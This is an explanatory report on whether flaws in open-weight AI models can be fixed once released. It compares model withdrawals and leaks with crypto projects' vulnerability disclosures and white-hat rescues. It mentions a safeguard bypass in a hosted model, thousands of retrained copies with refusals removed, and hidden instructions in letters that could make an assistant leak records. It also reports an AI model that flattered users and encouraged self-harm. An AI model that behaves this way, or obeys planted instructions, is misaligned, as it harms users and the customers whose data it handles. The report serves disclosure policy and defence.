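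Some developers may not do these tests, and the technical reports that Cisco examined from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral contain no evidence of them. One developer's precautions are less effective when attackers can download a competitor's model. For example, an attacker put off by Kimi K3.1 Pro's reduced hacking ability could switch to DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which scores higher by Moonshot's own figures.

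## Whether a fix or a withdrawal reaches the copies already made

The four views disagree first about how much anyone can change after a model's release. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want whoever finds a bypass to tell the developer first, because developers can usually fix it once they know. The other three views start from the observation that released copies stay as they are. Several companies have tried to withdraw models since 2023, and the results depended mostly on whether anyone else held the weights.

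### Two hosted models withdrawn in an evening

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. The US government's export controls reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Eastern Time that Friday, after Amazon reported a bypass in Fable 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic disabled both models late the same day.

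The US government's order to suspend access to Fable 5 applied only to foreign nationals, including some Anthropic employees, but the company had to cut off everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected to recalling a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow bypass.

Restoring access also meant changing settings on servers. Some US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's services the next day, and customers who used it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft regained access a little later.

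The order worked because every request to either model passed through computers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. Even with the legal power to recall an open-weight model, officials would have to find every holder of a copy, and many holders would be outside their jurisdiction.

In Anthropic's tests, less capable models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same software vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Kimi K2.7 also wrote the same demonstration attack, and Moonshot usually publishes its models' weights. Anthropic had an interest in showing that its model was no worse than others. But if its tests were right, the order stopped hundreds of millions of people from using Fable 5 and left the help that had worried the government available from other models.

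*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) draws a similar contrast between two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated the hosted GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released in August, which people were downloading more than three million times a month when the paper was written.

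### LLaMA and WizardLM-2

In February 2023, Meta released the weights of LLaMA, the first of its Llama models, only to researchers who applied for access. In early March, somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies and links, but users kept sharing the files between their machines. That July, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for anyone who accepted its licence.

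Full-access audits before release risk a similar leak from any organisation that receives the weights. Sharing them with a handful of auditors under contract is much safer than sharing them with a long list of approved researchers, but the developer still relies on each recipient's security as well as its own.

Microsoft's attempt to withdraw WizardLM-2 came closer to a true recall, because the company had published the model itself. Its researchers announced the model on 15 April 2024 and deleted it a few hours later. In an explanation the next day, reproduced by Android Authority, they said they had "accidentally missed" toxicity testing, a required check for abusive or offensive output. They had last released a model months earlier and did not know the new procedure.

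By then, several people had downloaded the model and put it back on GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. The file history on Hugging Face's *WizardLM-2-8x22B* page shows that one user uploaded a copy on 16 April, the day of the apology. Microsoft had little legal ground to object, since the licence, which the page lists as Apache 2.0, lets anyone redistribute the files and cannot be revoked.

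The withdrawal made people want the model more. OctoAI, which ran open models for customers, described a surge of interest from people on Reddit who assumed that a model withdrawn over toxicity must be toxic. Many of them made copies. Announcing a withdrawal may therefore increase the number of copies in circulation, at least in the first days, when few people have a copy.

Microsoft had withdrawn WizardLM-2 because a test was missing, and nobody had shown that the model was dangerous. OctoAI kept selling access to it and had another company, Vijil, run the missing kind of test. WizardLM-2 scored 98.33 out of 100 for avoiding toxic output, compared with 89.46 for the already public Mistral model that Microsoft had built it from. This suggests that the failed recall did no great harm, although OctoAI had a commercial interest in a good result. Only 50 of the 9,900 test prompts were deliberate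 attacks, so the test is weak evidence of how well the model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards.

More than two years later, the model was still easy to get. In July 2026, the re-uploaded copy on Hugging Face had 9,808 downloads in a month. In October 2026, OpenRouter's *WizardLM-2 8x22B* page still listed the model at 62 cents per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

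### Stable Diffusion 1.5

The people who wanted Stable Diffusion 1.5 withdrawn had a much more serious reason. The company Runway released this image generator in 2022, with funding from Stability AI. Its developers had trained it on data from LAION-5B, an index of more than five billion images on the web.

On 20 December 2023, Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) that the index included child sexual abuse material. Thiel compared images with databases of known abuse material and used software to look for similar ones, which outside organisations then checked. The search found more than 3,200 suspected images (O'Brien and Hadero, 2023, *Top AI image generators are getting trained on thousands of illegal pictures*). Thiel thought these images probably made it easier for models to produce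 new abuse imagery.

The non-profit behind LAION-5B took the index offline the day before the Stanford report came out. Eight months later, it published a cleaned version with more than 2,000 links removed. Neither step changed the models already trained on the old index. Later versions of Stable Diffusion made harmful images much harder to produce, but the report found that the older version was still the most popular model for generating explicit imagery. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection told O'Brien and Hadero, "We can't take that back," because so many people had the model on their own machines.

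Thiel advised making the old version hard to find. Legitimate platforms could stop offering it for download, especially where people often used it for abuse and it had no safeguards. It nevertheless stayed on Hugging Face until 29 August 2024. In the month before it disappeared, people downloaded it more than six million times, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024). One person or program can download a model repeatedly, so there were fewer new holders than downloads, but the eight-month delay still allowed many more copies.

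The reason for the removal is disputed. The IEEE Spectrum article's writers believed it was prompted by their questions to the companies about why the model was still available. Hugging Face said it had not removed the model. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* reports that Runway, which had removed it, called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models that nobody was actively maintaining.

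Stable Diffusion 1.5 remained on Civitai, another site for sharing image generators, along with hundreds of models derived from it. Civitai said it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse. Copies later reappeared on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *stable-diffusion-v1-5-archive* page, still online in July 2026, links to a file identical to Runway's original and says that people need old models for purposes such as testing.

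This history is a problem for finders who plan to keep a misuse flaw secret until the model is obsolete, because a model isn't obsolete for an attacker until something newer gives the same harmful help as freely. Newer image generators were better in most ways, but people who wanted explicit images preferred the old one because the new ones restricted such images more.

Google also used LAION data to build an image generator, Imagen. In 2022, after an audit of the data found pornography and racist slurs, Google decided not to make the model public, so it had no copies to recall.

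### Whom the remaining measures reach

A developer that cannot recall a model can still reduce the number of people using the old version. Each of the available measures reaches a different group:

| Measure | Whom it reaches | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A corrected version | Operators who hear about it and install it | Anyone who prefers the old version |
| A warning on the download page | New users, and holders who come back to the page | Holders who never return, and people who download from a copy elsewhere |
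| Removal by a hosting platform | People who would have downloaded the model there | Existing holders, and users of other sites or torrents |
| A filter at a firm that runs the model for others | That firm's customers | People who run the model themselves |
| A licence clause requiring the latest version | Companies that take their contracts seriously | People who already ignore the licence |

Warnings are easy to issue, but copies of a model often omit them. The re-uploaded WizardLM-2 page reproduces Microsoft's enthusiastic launch text and does not mention the missed test. By contrast, Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the page for one copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, opens with a notice that the original is "now deprecated". A finder who wants a warning to reach new users may need to contact both the developer and the people who maintain popular copies.

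Platforms can remove material only from their own sites. Under pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models made to imitate real people, often for nonconsensual pornography. Users then moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. When a developer releases a model by BitTorrent, as Mistral has done, no platform can remove the original files.

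Rebecca Portnoff of Thorn, an organisation that fights child sexual abuse, has proposed that platforms share hashes of misused models, as they already do for abuse images. A platform could then recognise a banned model if someone uploaded an unaltered copy. But changing even a small part of a file completely changes its ordinary hash. The archive of Stable Diffusion 1.5 offers both the exact original and a version converted to a more compact number format, and a list containing only the original's hash would miss the converted version. Platforms would need a way to recognise altered weights, and Casper and colleagues count tracing where a model came from among the unsolved problems in this field.

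Filters at firms that serve the model work only if the firms choose to use them. A firm may disagree with a developer's withdrawal, as OctoAI did when it kept offering WizardLM-2, and OctoAI had test results to support its choice. Developers can also publish a filter alongside the weights. Anyone running the model can switch the filter off, but an operator who wants protection will leave it on, so publishing one is a reasonable response to a flaw that puts operators at risk.

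Some licences include an obligation to update. The CreativeML OpenRAIL-M licence, released with the first Stable Diffusion in August 2022 and listed on the original Hugging Face page for *stable-diffusion-v1-5*, requires users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version of the model. It also reserves the licensor's right to update the model electronically and to restrict use that breaks the licence, remotely if necessary. However, the weights are just a file of numbers, and the licence gives the developer no technical means of changing that file on someone else's computer.

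It is also unclear what the clause required of people who used Stable Diffusion 1.5. Runway released that version. Stability AI released the later ones and stresses that it never released or maintained 1.5. A user could argue that a later version from another company is a different product. The clause might still persuade a large firm's lawyers to insist on updates, which would help with operator-facing flaws, but the risk of breaching a contract is unlikely to deter someone producing illegal images.

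### A hypothetical update

Suppose 1,000 operators hold a model with a known flaw. The developer publishes a corrected version, and 900 of them install it. This hypothetical example illustrates why the same update affects the two kinds of flaw so differently.

Suppose a flaw is operator-facing and 900 of 1,000 operators update. If every operator faces the same risk, total exposure falls by nine-tenths. Otherwise, the reduction depends on who updates. If the 100 operators who do not update each serve ten times as many customers as each of the others, and each smaller operator counts as one unit of exposure, the total falls from 1,900 units to 1,000, or by about 47%. Exposure could also fall by more than nine-tenths if the biggest firms have security staff who update promptly.

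The reduction also depends on what attackers learn from the announcement. The expected number of successful attacks is the number of operators who have not updated multiplied by the rate of successful attacks on each. If publishing the flaw raises that rate tenfold for the remaining 100, the total returns to its original level, and all of the damage falls on them.

If a share *u* of operators updates, publication reduces the total number of successful attacks only if the rate of successful attacks on each operator who hasn't updated rises by a factor of less than 1/(1 − *u*). That limit is 2 if half of operators update and 100 if 99% do. This supports telling the developer first, announcing the flaw when the corrected version is released, and withholding the attack method until most operators have had time to install the new version. With open weights, though, nobody can measure *u*, because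 the developer can count downloads of the new version but cannot see whether the people who downloaded it have stopped using the old one.

If the flaw allows misuse and five of the 1,000 holders want harmful help, those five have no reason to update, so they will all be among the 100 who keep the old version. Even if 999 holders updated, the last one could still use the old copy and upload it for others, as people did with WizardLM-2 within a day.

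The update may still make the old version harder for newcomers to find, but that matters less when they can quickly find copies without any safeguards.

### Altered copies in circulation

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the safeguards deliberately removed appeared after its release in August 2025. They put the number of such versions on Hugging Face, across all advanced open-weight models, in the thousands. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues counted thousands of text models that people had retrained to disable their safeguards. They add that altered image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

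These figures are rough. Casper and colleagues point to searches of Hugging Face for the labels "uncensored" and "abliterated", which hobbyists use for models that no longer refuse requests. Such searches miss private and unlabeled copies. They can also count one altered model several times, because users often republish it in different file formats. The number of published versions does not show how many people use them or how many of those people mean harm.

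Even a few good copies weaken the case for fixing a misuse flaw, because better refusal training in the next release of gpt-oss would not affect the altered versions of the current one.

Operator-facing flaws are harder to correct in altered copies. Many companies retrain an open-weight model on their own data before they use it. To install a correction, they must repeat that training on the corrected weights, which takes time and money. The training may also undo the correction. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that users can weaken a model's safety training by accident, and that standard tests often don't detect this. An operator who retrains a corrected model should therefore check for the original flaw before relying on the fix.

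Some people who run a model without safeguards would still want protection from outsiders. Someone who uses an uncensored model to sort their email is as exposed to hidden instructions as the insurance company that uses a model to process incoming letters. But they would probably reject a corrected version that also refused more of their requests. If a developer can separate the two changes, releasing the fix for hidden instructions on its own would give more people who have copies a reason to install it.

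## What happened when crypto projects disclosed flaws they could not fix

Crypto projects have repeatedly had to warn people about flaws that no developer could fix for them. Public payment records show roughly how much money people moved to safety after a warning and how much thieves took.

Fixing a cryptocurrency is difficult even when its developers can write a patch. The computers on the network must all apply the same rules about which payments are valid. If a patch changes those rules, people who install it early risk having the rest of the network ignore their payments. Developers have to persuade a large majority to switch at about the same time, and they have no authority to order it. An immutable contract is harder still to fix, because its code cannot be edited even if every user agrees. After the theft from The DAO in 2016, most of Ethereum's users agreed to change the ledger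 itself to return the money. A minority refused, which split the currency in two, and later projects have not been able to count on a similar rescue.

Thieves can also turn these flaws into money unusually fast. Exploiting a contract gets them coins that they can sell on an exchange, often without giving a name, while someone who steals a company's data has to find a buyer. An attacker can profit even from a flaw that only destroys coins, by betting that the price will fall and then using the flaw.

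### Fixes that hid their purpose

Developers who could still get a patch to most of a network have sometimes concealed what the patch was for. In April 2018, Cory Fields, who works on Bitcoin's main software, found a flaw in the software of Bitcoin Cash, a currency derived from Bitcoin. A specially made payment could have split the network into two halves that rejected each other's transactions. Nearly half of the network had already installed the faulty version.

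Fields explains in *Responsible disclosure in the era of cryptocurrencies* that he reported the flaw anonymously because he feared for his safety. The code was public, so somebody else might have found the flaw and used it the next day. A signed report would then have proved that Fields had known how to carry out an attack that could have cost people billions of dollars.

Fields could not find a disclosure policy or an encryption key for any of the lead developers. On 25 April, he used a throwaway account to ask for a key, received one about five hours later and sent an encrypted report. The website then flagged his account, so he sent the report again by another route. Two days after the first report, the developers proposed a change that fixed the flaw without mentioning it. The public learned about the flaw on 7 May, and nobody had exploited it.

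Bitcoin's own developers went further that September. After receiving an anonymous report of a flaw that could crash other people's software, they realised that it might also let an attacker create coins from nothing. They released a patch and described only the crashes, which gave users a good reason to upgrade without telling attackers about the more valuable use. They disclosed the rest after much of the network had installed the patch.

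In March 2018, the developers of Zcash, a cryptocurrency designed to keep payments private, discovered that a published file could help someone counterfeit coins. They removed the file, falsely said they had lost it, and included the fix in an already planned upgrade about eight months after the discovery. They did not tell the public about the flaw until February 2019. Because Zcash conceals payments, it remains unclear whether anyone had used it.

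These deceptions protected people, but they gave users a reason to doubt what developers say about the next patch. Publishing an honest account afterwards, as Bitcoin's developers did, limits that doubt.

Secrecy is harder to keep when many projects have copied the same code. In 2017, researchers found flaws in a code library used by the currency Zcoin, then found more than 1,600 public copies of the library. They could not warn that many people in confidence, so they narrowed the list to fewer than ten working currencies and warned four that they trusted. The first project to publish a patch would reveal the flaw to people who could attack the others, and thieves stole from one currency this way.

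A developer of open-weight models could do what Bitcoin's developers did and promote a corrected model for its better performance while saying little about the flaw it removes. Some operators would install it without needing to know more. But Bitcoin users who were slow to upgrade still got some protection once most of the network rejected the counterfeit coins, whereas someone running an old copy of a model gets none from other people's upgrades.

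### Multichain tells users to revoke permissions

Multichain ran a service for moving tokens from one blockchain to another. Users gave its contracts permission to take tokens from their wallets, and often made the permission unlimited so that they would not have to grant it again. On 10 January 2022, the security company Dedaub privately reported two serious flaws, one of which let an attacker use those permissions to take users' tokens, according to Revoke.cash's *2022 Multichain Hack*.

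Dedaub's *Phantom Functions and the Billion-dollar No-op* estimated that $431 million was exposed on Ethereum alone. Almost 5,000 accounts there had given the contracts unlimited access to their wrapped ether, a token that represents Ethereum's own currency.

Nobody could upgrade the faulty contracts, and only wallet owners could revoke the permissions they had granted. On 17 January, Multichain publicly told users to revoke permissions for six tokens. Its notice did not explain the attack, but the contracts' code was public, and the list of affected tokens showed attackers where to look. They started taking money almost immediately, and by the next day they had taken 445 wrapped ether, worth $1.4 million (CoinDesk's *Multichain Says $1.4M in Ether Siphoned From Users* (2022)).

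Thieves still did not get most of the exposed money. Dedaub reported that the number of exposed accounts fell substantially, especially among those holding wrapped ether. At the time of its report, thieves had taken about 0.5% of the directly exposed funds. The losses kept growing. The Block's *Multichain vulnerability put a billion dollars at risk* counted about 1,150 ether lost, of which 320 had been returned. Revoke.cash now puts the total at roughly $5.5 million across several blockchains. Victims and rescuers recovered about half, partly because white hats moved some of the money first and partly because some attackers returned most of what they had taken.

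Multichain's messages may have slowed the response, because a hurried reader could easily have noticed only the reassuring parts. It said it had fixed the flaw, although the old permissions were still dangerous. Two days after the first notice, it announced that assets held in its own systems were safe, but warned that the six tokens in users' wallets were "always at risk" until users revoked the permissions (The Defiant's *Multichain Recovers Some Stolen ETH After Hit by $1.9M Exploit*).

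Revoking a permission ends the danger at once, but many people had little reason to hurry because their accounts held no wrapped ether that week. If they received some a year later without having revoked the permission, a thief could take it. Multichain closed in July 2023, two months after Chinese police detained its chief executive, so no company remains to repeat the warning. Revoke.cash reports that thieves were still emptying wallets through the old contracts in 2026.

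### Balancer tells depositors to leave

Balancer is an exchange that runs on smart contracts. People deposit tokens in shared pools, and traders pay a fee to swap one token for another with the pools. On 11 August 2023, a white hat hacker reported that a rounding error could let an attacker empty some of the pools.

Balancer had more control than Multichain. Its team could pause some pools while still letting people withdraw, and could block trading in others by changing upgradeable contracts those pools relied on. These measures cut the money at risk from $242 million to $40 million, according to the *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review* by Immunefi, the bounty company that handled the bug report.

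Balancer had to warn the public about the remaining pools. On 22 August, its *Vulnerability found in some pools* labelled each affected pool "mitigated" or "at risk" and told depositors in the at-risk pools to withdraw immediately. A personalised page showed users what to do about their own deposits. The pools still at risk held about 4% of all the money in Balancer, which Fernau calculated as roughly $33 million in *Balancer Discloses Critical Vulnerability With $33M At Risk*. Balancer withheld the technical details until the money was safe.

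Immunefi says that most of the funds at risk were moved out within 48 hours, and that 95% of depositors in the pools Balancer could not protect withdrew without loss. The 95% is a share of depositors, so the share of money may have been different. Immunefi has an interest in a good outcome, since it sells the service that brought in the vulnerability report.

Five days after the warning, the security company BlockSec saw attackers using the flaw. They took more than $2.12 million from pools that Balancer could not pause. *Balancer* (2023), published by Rekt, a website that chronicles crypto thefts, suggests that the public list of vulnerable pools prompted the attacks. Balancer could hardly have withheld the list, because depositors needed it to decide whether to withdraw their money. Rekt also notes that Balancer had said only $565,000 remained at risk. If so, its last estimate was much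 too low and may have reassured some depositors who should have withdrawn.

The warning also drove away people who were in no danger. According to the news site Unchained, users withdrew more than $200 million from the current version of Balancer while the team estimated that $10 million was still at risk. Balancer lost those users' business and shut down the affected type of pool indefinitely. Even so, Balancer Maxis (2023), a group of contributors to the project, reported very few complaints about lost funds and was glad that many users had been able to leave in time.

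### Whether silence would have been safer

The two warnings compare as follows:

| | Multichain | Balancer |
|---|---|---|
| Private report | 10 January 2022 | 11 August 2023 |
| Public warning | 17 January 2022 | 22 August 2023 |
| What the warning revealed | Six affected tokens | The affected pools |
| What users had to do | Revoke permissions | Withdraw deposits |
| Money exposed at the warning | $431 million on Ethereum, more elsewhere | $33 million to $40 million, after measures that had protected about $200 million |
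| Money taken afterwards | About $5.5 million, roughly half of it recovered | More than $2.12 million |

There were no known thefts before either warning, and the warnings probably prompted the thefts that followed. The warnings were not necessarily a mistake, because without them somebody might still have found the flaw and stolen far more from people who didn't know about it.

Staying silent about a flaw has an expected cost of *pE*, where *E* is the money exposed and *p* is the chance that a thief would find the flaw and take everything. If *L* is the money lost after a warning, the warning is better when *p* is greater than *L*/*E*.

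Multichain users lost about $3 million out of at least $431 million, so warning them was worthwhile if the chance of a total theft without a warning was above about 0.7%. Counting all the money that attackers took, including what was returned, raises the threshold to 1.3%. For Balancer, $2.12 million out of $40 million gives a threshold of about 5%. Neither project could have been confident that secrecy would keep the risk below these thresholds. Multichain's permissions would have stayed open for years, giving attackers plenty of time to find the flaw.

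The calculation is crude because a thief might have taken only part of the money, and because it leaves out users' fees and the business Balancer lost. It also holds only if the warning reduced the exposure. If nobody had been able to revoke a permission or withdraw a deposit, both warnings would have helped attackers and left the potential victims as exposed as before.

### When a warning is too vague or too early

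Publishing a flaw does not necessarily warn the people who need to know. The first version of Uniswap, another exchange, was built from contracts that nobody could change. Specialists had publicly documented a weakness in how it handled certain tokens well before attackers exploited that weakness to drain a pool in April 2020. To protect themselves, depositors would have had to come across a technical document and realise that it applied to the token in their pool. Multichain and Balancer, by contrast, told people directly what was affected and what to do.

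Advice to a developer can be too general as well. During an audit in 2021, the security company Trail of Bits warned Balancer about rounding errors, which few people then considered a major threat. In November 2025, attackers used a rounding error to take more than $100 million from Balancer. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) does not establish that this was the weakness the company had reported in 2021. The audit gave Balancer a reason to check its calculations, but depositors could not have learned from it which pool to leave or when.

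A precise warning can do harm if it comes before defenders are ready. In July 2023, attackers exploited a flaw in some versions of the compiler for Vyper, a programming language for smart contracts. A compiler turns a programmer's code into code a machine can run, so the flaw affected contracts that several projects had compiled with those versions. Researchers took just over two hours to identify the vulnerable versions. Some people published the version numbers while white-hat hackers were still trying to move money to safety.

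OtterSec's *Vyper hack timeline* (2023), written by a participant in the rescue, estimates that another half hour of secrecy could have saved $18 million. That estimate is counterfactual, but security companies do have an incentive to explain attacks too soon, because they get publicity for being first and other people bear the losses.

Longer secrecy has worked when every affected project could protect itself. On 14 April 2022, the auditing company ChainSecurity privately told the exchange Curve, and other projects that used Curve's prices, about a way to manipulate those prices. It published the details almost six months later, in *Curve LP Oracle Manipulation* (2022), after all the teams had secured their projects. This worked because a few teams could remove the danger for their users, whereas Multichain needed thousands of strangers to act for themselves and could not tell them all in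 confidence.

### Contracts that nobody maintains

Someone who finds a flaw may not be able to reach anyone. *Automated Attack Synthesis for Constant Product Market Makers* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes CPMM-Exploiter, a tool that searches for flaws in how tokens interact with a common type of exchange and builds a working attack to confirm each one. In January and February 2024, the researchers ran it on more than 44,000 contracts on Ethereum and Binance's blockchain and found 18 that an attacker could steal from.

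Han and colleagues tried to notify the people responsible for the tokens, but those people had abandoned the projects or could not be reached. The team therefore kept its code private, replaced the tokens' names with numbers and began reporting the flaws to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. They also consulted SEAL 911, a group of researchers who respond to crypto emergencies, and wrote that they hoped somebody would find an ethical way to handle abandoned projects.

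Only about $12,900 was at stake across all 18 flaws, and one flaw accounted for $5,600 of it. The tool was more dangerous, because it had found 21 of 23 flaws that thieves had used in the past, and publishing it could have helped people attack many other contracts. But withholding it kept honest developers from using it to check their tokens before launch. People with money in the 18 exchanges could still have withdrawn it if anyone had told them which tokens to avoid, but naming the tokens would also have alerted thieves. With so little money involved, staying quiet was reasonable, but it left those people unprotected.

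Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues faced a similar difficulty and decided to publish *Liquefaction* (2024). They had built a wallet that lets people secretly rent or share a crypto account. Many systems, including organisations whose members vote with their tokens, assume that one person controls each account. With this wallet, somebody could buy those votes without leaving a direct record.

No company is responsible for that assumption, and many of the contracts that depend on it cannot change. Austgen and colleagues concluded that this made "complete, private disclosure impossible". They privately told the organisations they considered most at risk, including Lido, Optimism and Arbitrum, as well as companies whose technology could host such a wallet. They then released the code, partly because practitioners had dismissed earlier research as purely theoretical.

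Publishing Liquefaction is easier to defend than publishing CPMM-Exploiter would have been. Liquefaction has legitimate uses, such as letting a group raise money without revealing its budget to rival bidders, and it does not let a stranger empty somebody's account. New projects can defend against it by requiring proof that a person fully controls their account's key, although this is expensive on Ethereum. Existing contracts that cannot add the check remain exposed, so publication mostly protects future systems.

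After the 2016 theft from The DAO, the CVE board discussed using its catalogue to warn people about contracts without maintainers, but did not reach a decision. In 2018, one company filed 401 reports, apparently after using a script to search for vulnerable code. MITRE, which manages the entries, assigned about 500 CVE numbers to contract flaws that year and no more than 11 in any year since.

di Angelo and Salzer (2026), in *Smart Contracts Claimed Vulnerable by the CVE Database*, looked at all 568 entries for contracts and related code up to July 2026. They could link 491 of them to a particular deployed contract, after setting aside six whose claims were plainly wrong. For another 45, they could not confirm which contract the entry described. They did not test whether the remaining claims were true.

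In their view, a report about a single contract may have limited value when nobody can receive it in confidence, the contract cannot be changed, and publication would help attackers. A catalogue entry is more useful for a shared library, because a maintainer can release a fixed version and other developers can check which version they have. The same would probably apply to an open-weight model. An entry that identified a vulnerable version could help a company check whether it was running that version, but only if someone at the company read the entry.

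People at risk are sometimes easier to find in crypto than in AI, because blockchains show which accounts are exposed. While investigating another set of flaws, Dedaub had a list of 564 addresses and thought the right response would include contacting potential victims directly (Dedaub's *Mass Disclosure of Griefing Vulnerabilities*). But an address does not come with a name or an email account, so even a complete list may not let a finder warn anyone.

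Specialists can also search for copied code. After the company Thirdweb disclosed a widespread flaw in December 2023, a small group searched millions of contracts on six blockchains and contacted the affected teams (Estoup and Aisenson, 2023). Someone who finds a flaw in an open-weight model can search Hugging Face for altered versions and write to their publishers, but cannot search the private computers where companies and individuals run their copies.

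### Which open-weight flaws a warning can help with

Most people with money at risk in Multichain and Balancer could protect it in a few minutes, and they would suffer the loss themselves if they did nothing. The same can be true of an operator-facing flaw in an open-weight model. The insurer whose assistant reads letters can restrict the assistant's access to files, and a company whose public chatbot gives dangerous advice can take it offline, or add a filter if it has one that works.

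Acting on a warning may be harder for an operator than it was for a depositor. Someone who left a Balancer pool could put the money elsewhere. An insurer that switches off its assistant has to find staff to read the letters, and a company that has retrained a model on its own data cannot quickly change to another. An operator may therefore decide to accept the risk. Whoever issues the warning should offer a less disruptive step than shutting the system down, such as removing one permission, and specify exactly which versions are affected. They should also state plainly what remains dangerous, which Multichain failed to do.

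The person who can act is also not always the one who gets hurt. Depositors were protecting their own money, but an insurer's assistant may leak the records of customers who do not know that it uses an open-weight model. Those customers cannot change the assistant's settings, and the insurer has less reason to hurry if it expects them to bear most of the harm. Public warnings are least likely to help when an operator has forgotten about an old system, as owners of empty wallets forgot about their permissions.

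A misuse flaw usually meets neither condition, because the person holding the model wants the harmful help and the potential victims have nothing to withdraw. Hosting companies are the exception. There are few enough large ones that a finder could tell many of them privately, as ChainSecurity told the projects that relied on Curve.

Each depositor who left Balancer also reduced the amount a thief could steal from those who stayed, but a holder who gives up an old version of a model does not make a bypass any less useful to the other holders.

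## Rescuing what is at risk by using the flaw first

A warning protects only the people who see it and act on it. Some owners of crypto accounts never reply, and others have forgotten the money they left in an old contract. Defenders sometimes protect these owners with a counter-exploit, using the flaw to take the money before an attacker can. This looks like theft on the blockchain until the rescuers return the money.

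### From the report to the refund

Panoptic's *Position Spoofing Post Mortem* describes a three-day rescue in August 2025. Panoptic runs a platform for trading options with cryptocurrency. On Monday 25 August, a researcher from the security platform Cantina told Panoptic about a flaw that would let an attacker take nearly all the money in its contracts. The team spent four hours checking that the attack worked, then called in Cantina's emergency staff and SEAL 911, the crypto emergency hotline.

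Panoptic began by privately telling every user it could find to withdraw. By nine the next morning, users had taken out $2.35 million. Much of the remaining money was in two wallets whose owners nobody could identify. On Wednesday, a volunteer who moderated Panoptic's chat server connected one of the wallets to a member, and the exchange Binance reached the owners at SEAL 911's request. They withdrew nearly $1.25 million, which left about $550,000 at risk.

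On Thursday, Panoptic used the flaw to take more than 98% of the money still at risk. Users had already moved over $4 million themselves, so the private warnings protected more than seven times as much money as the counter-exploit. Better wording might have led users to act sooner. One user read that Panoptic was "investigating" the flaw, took this to mean that nobody had confirmed it, and left their money in.

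Secrecy mattered most during preparation, because anyone who obtained the rescue code could have used it to steal. One developer wrote the code on a single computer and kept it off shared websites. Immunefi's *How to Run a War Room* recommends limiting the team to three roles, because each extra person slows decisions and makes a leak more likely. Panoptic also sent its transactions by a private route so that thieves watching the network could not copy them. Its first attempt failed because the service it used limited the number of requests, and the service's staff had to lift the limit.

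A rescue also has to take almost everything at once. Once the transaction appears on a public blockchain, anyone can study it and use the same method on whatever remains. Panoptic tested its code beforehand to check that it would leave each market nearly empty.

The company then had to give the money back. It moved the funds to an address that carried its name, promised to publish its calculation of each user's share and invited people to dispute the figures. It intended to repay everyone in the tokens they had deposited, so that nobody would lose from a change in prices. It also had to warn users about possible fake refund sites. The researcher who reported the flaw received $250,000.

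### The DAO and the Parity wallets

Panoptic could authorise a rescue from its own contracts, but in 2016 nobody had clear authority over The DAO. A thief had taken 3.6 million ether, then worth about $60 million, according to Protos' *The DAO hacked again, but this time it’s the good guys*. The developers said they would close the fund and repay its investors, but Fortune (2016) explained that no controlling authority could reverse a transaction. White-hat hackers calling themselves Robin Hood intervened.

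One of them was Griff Green, who worked for Slock.it, the company that had written The DAO's code. Green's White Hat Group secured around 10% of all the ether in existence, according to Crypto Valley Journal. Green told cryptonewz (2026) that the group also used the flaw to hack people who were trying to steal with it.

The change to Ethereum's ledger that split the currency restored about 97% of The DAO's money to investors. The other 3% was harder to assign, partly because some people had paid more than the standard price for their tokens and others had given theirs up to form offshoots of the fund. Its value grew enormously as the price of ether rose. *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* (Harrison, 2026) reports that in January 2026 the money's caretakers pledged more than 75,000 ether, worth $116 million by November, to improving Ethereum's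 security. They set some aside for people who might still claim it. Green told Unchained (2026) that "we never touched any of those funds" in the intervening years. The original investors had to rely on that restraint, because nobody had agreed in advance how long the rescuers could hold the money or what would happen to unclaimed funds.

In 2026, white hats removed more than 50 ether, worth over $100,000, from an insecure contract where it had sat, still at risk, since The DAO's time. Protos quotes a member of the Security Alliance (SEAL), the non-profit behind SEAL 911, who called this a "long-planned whitehat rescue". The owners were lucky that no thief had taken the money in those ten years.

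In July 2017, a thief exploited a flaw in a wallet contract written by the company Parity. The contract let several people share control of an account. The thief took about 150,000 ether, worth roughly $30 million, from three wallets. The White Hat Group then used the same flaw to empty the other vulnerable wallets it could find, securing more than twice as much ether as the thief had stolen. It announced that it would return each owner's money in a new wallet with the same settings but without the flaw.

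The White Hat Group had no time to ask the owners of the Parity wallets for permission. An owner who checked the blockchain that day would have seen only that a stranger had emptied the wallet. The rescue was much easier to justify because the theft had already begun and the thief could have reached the other wallets next.

### Primitive Finance and the Nomad bridge

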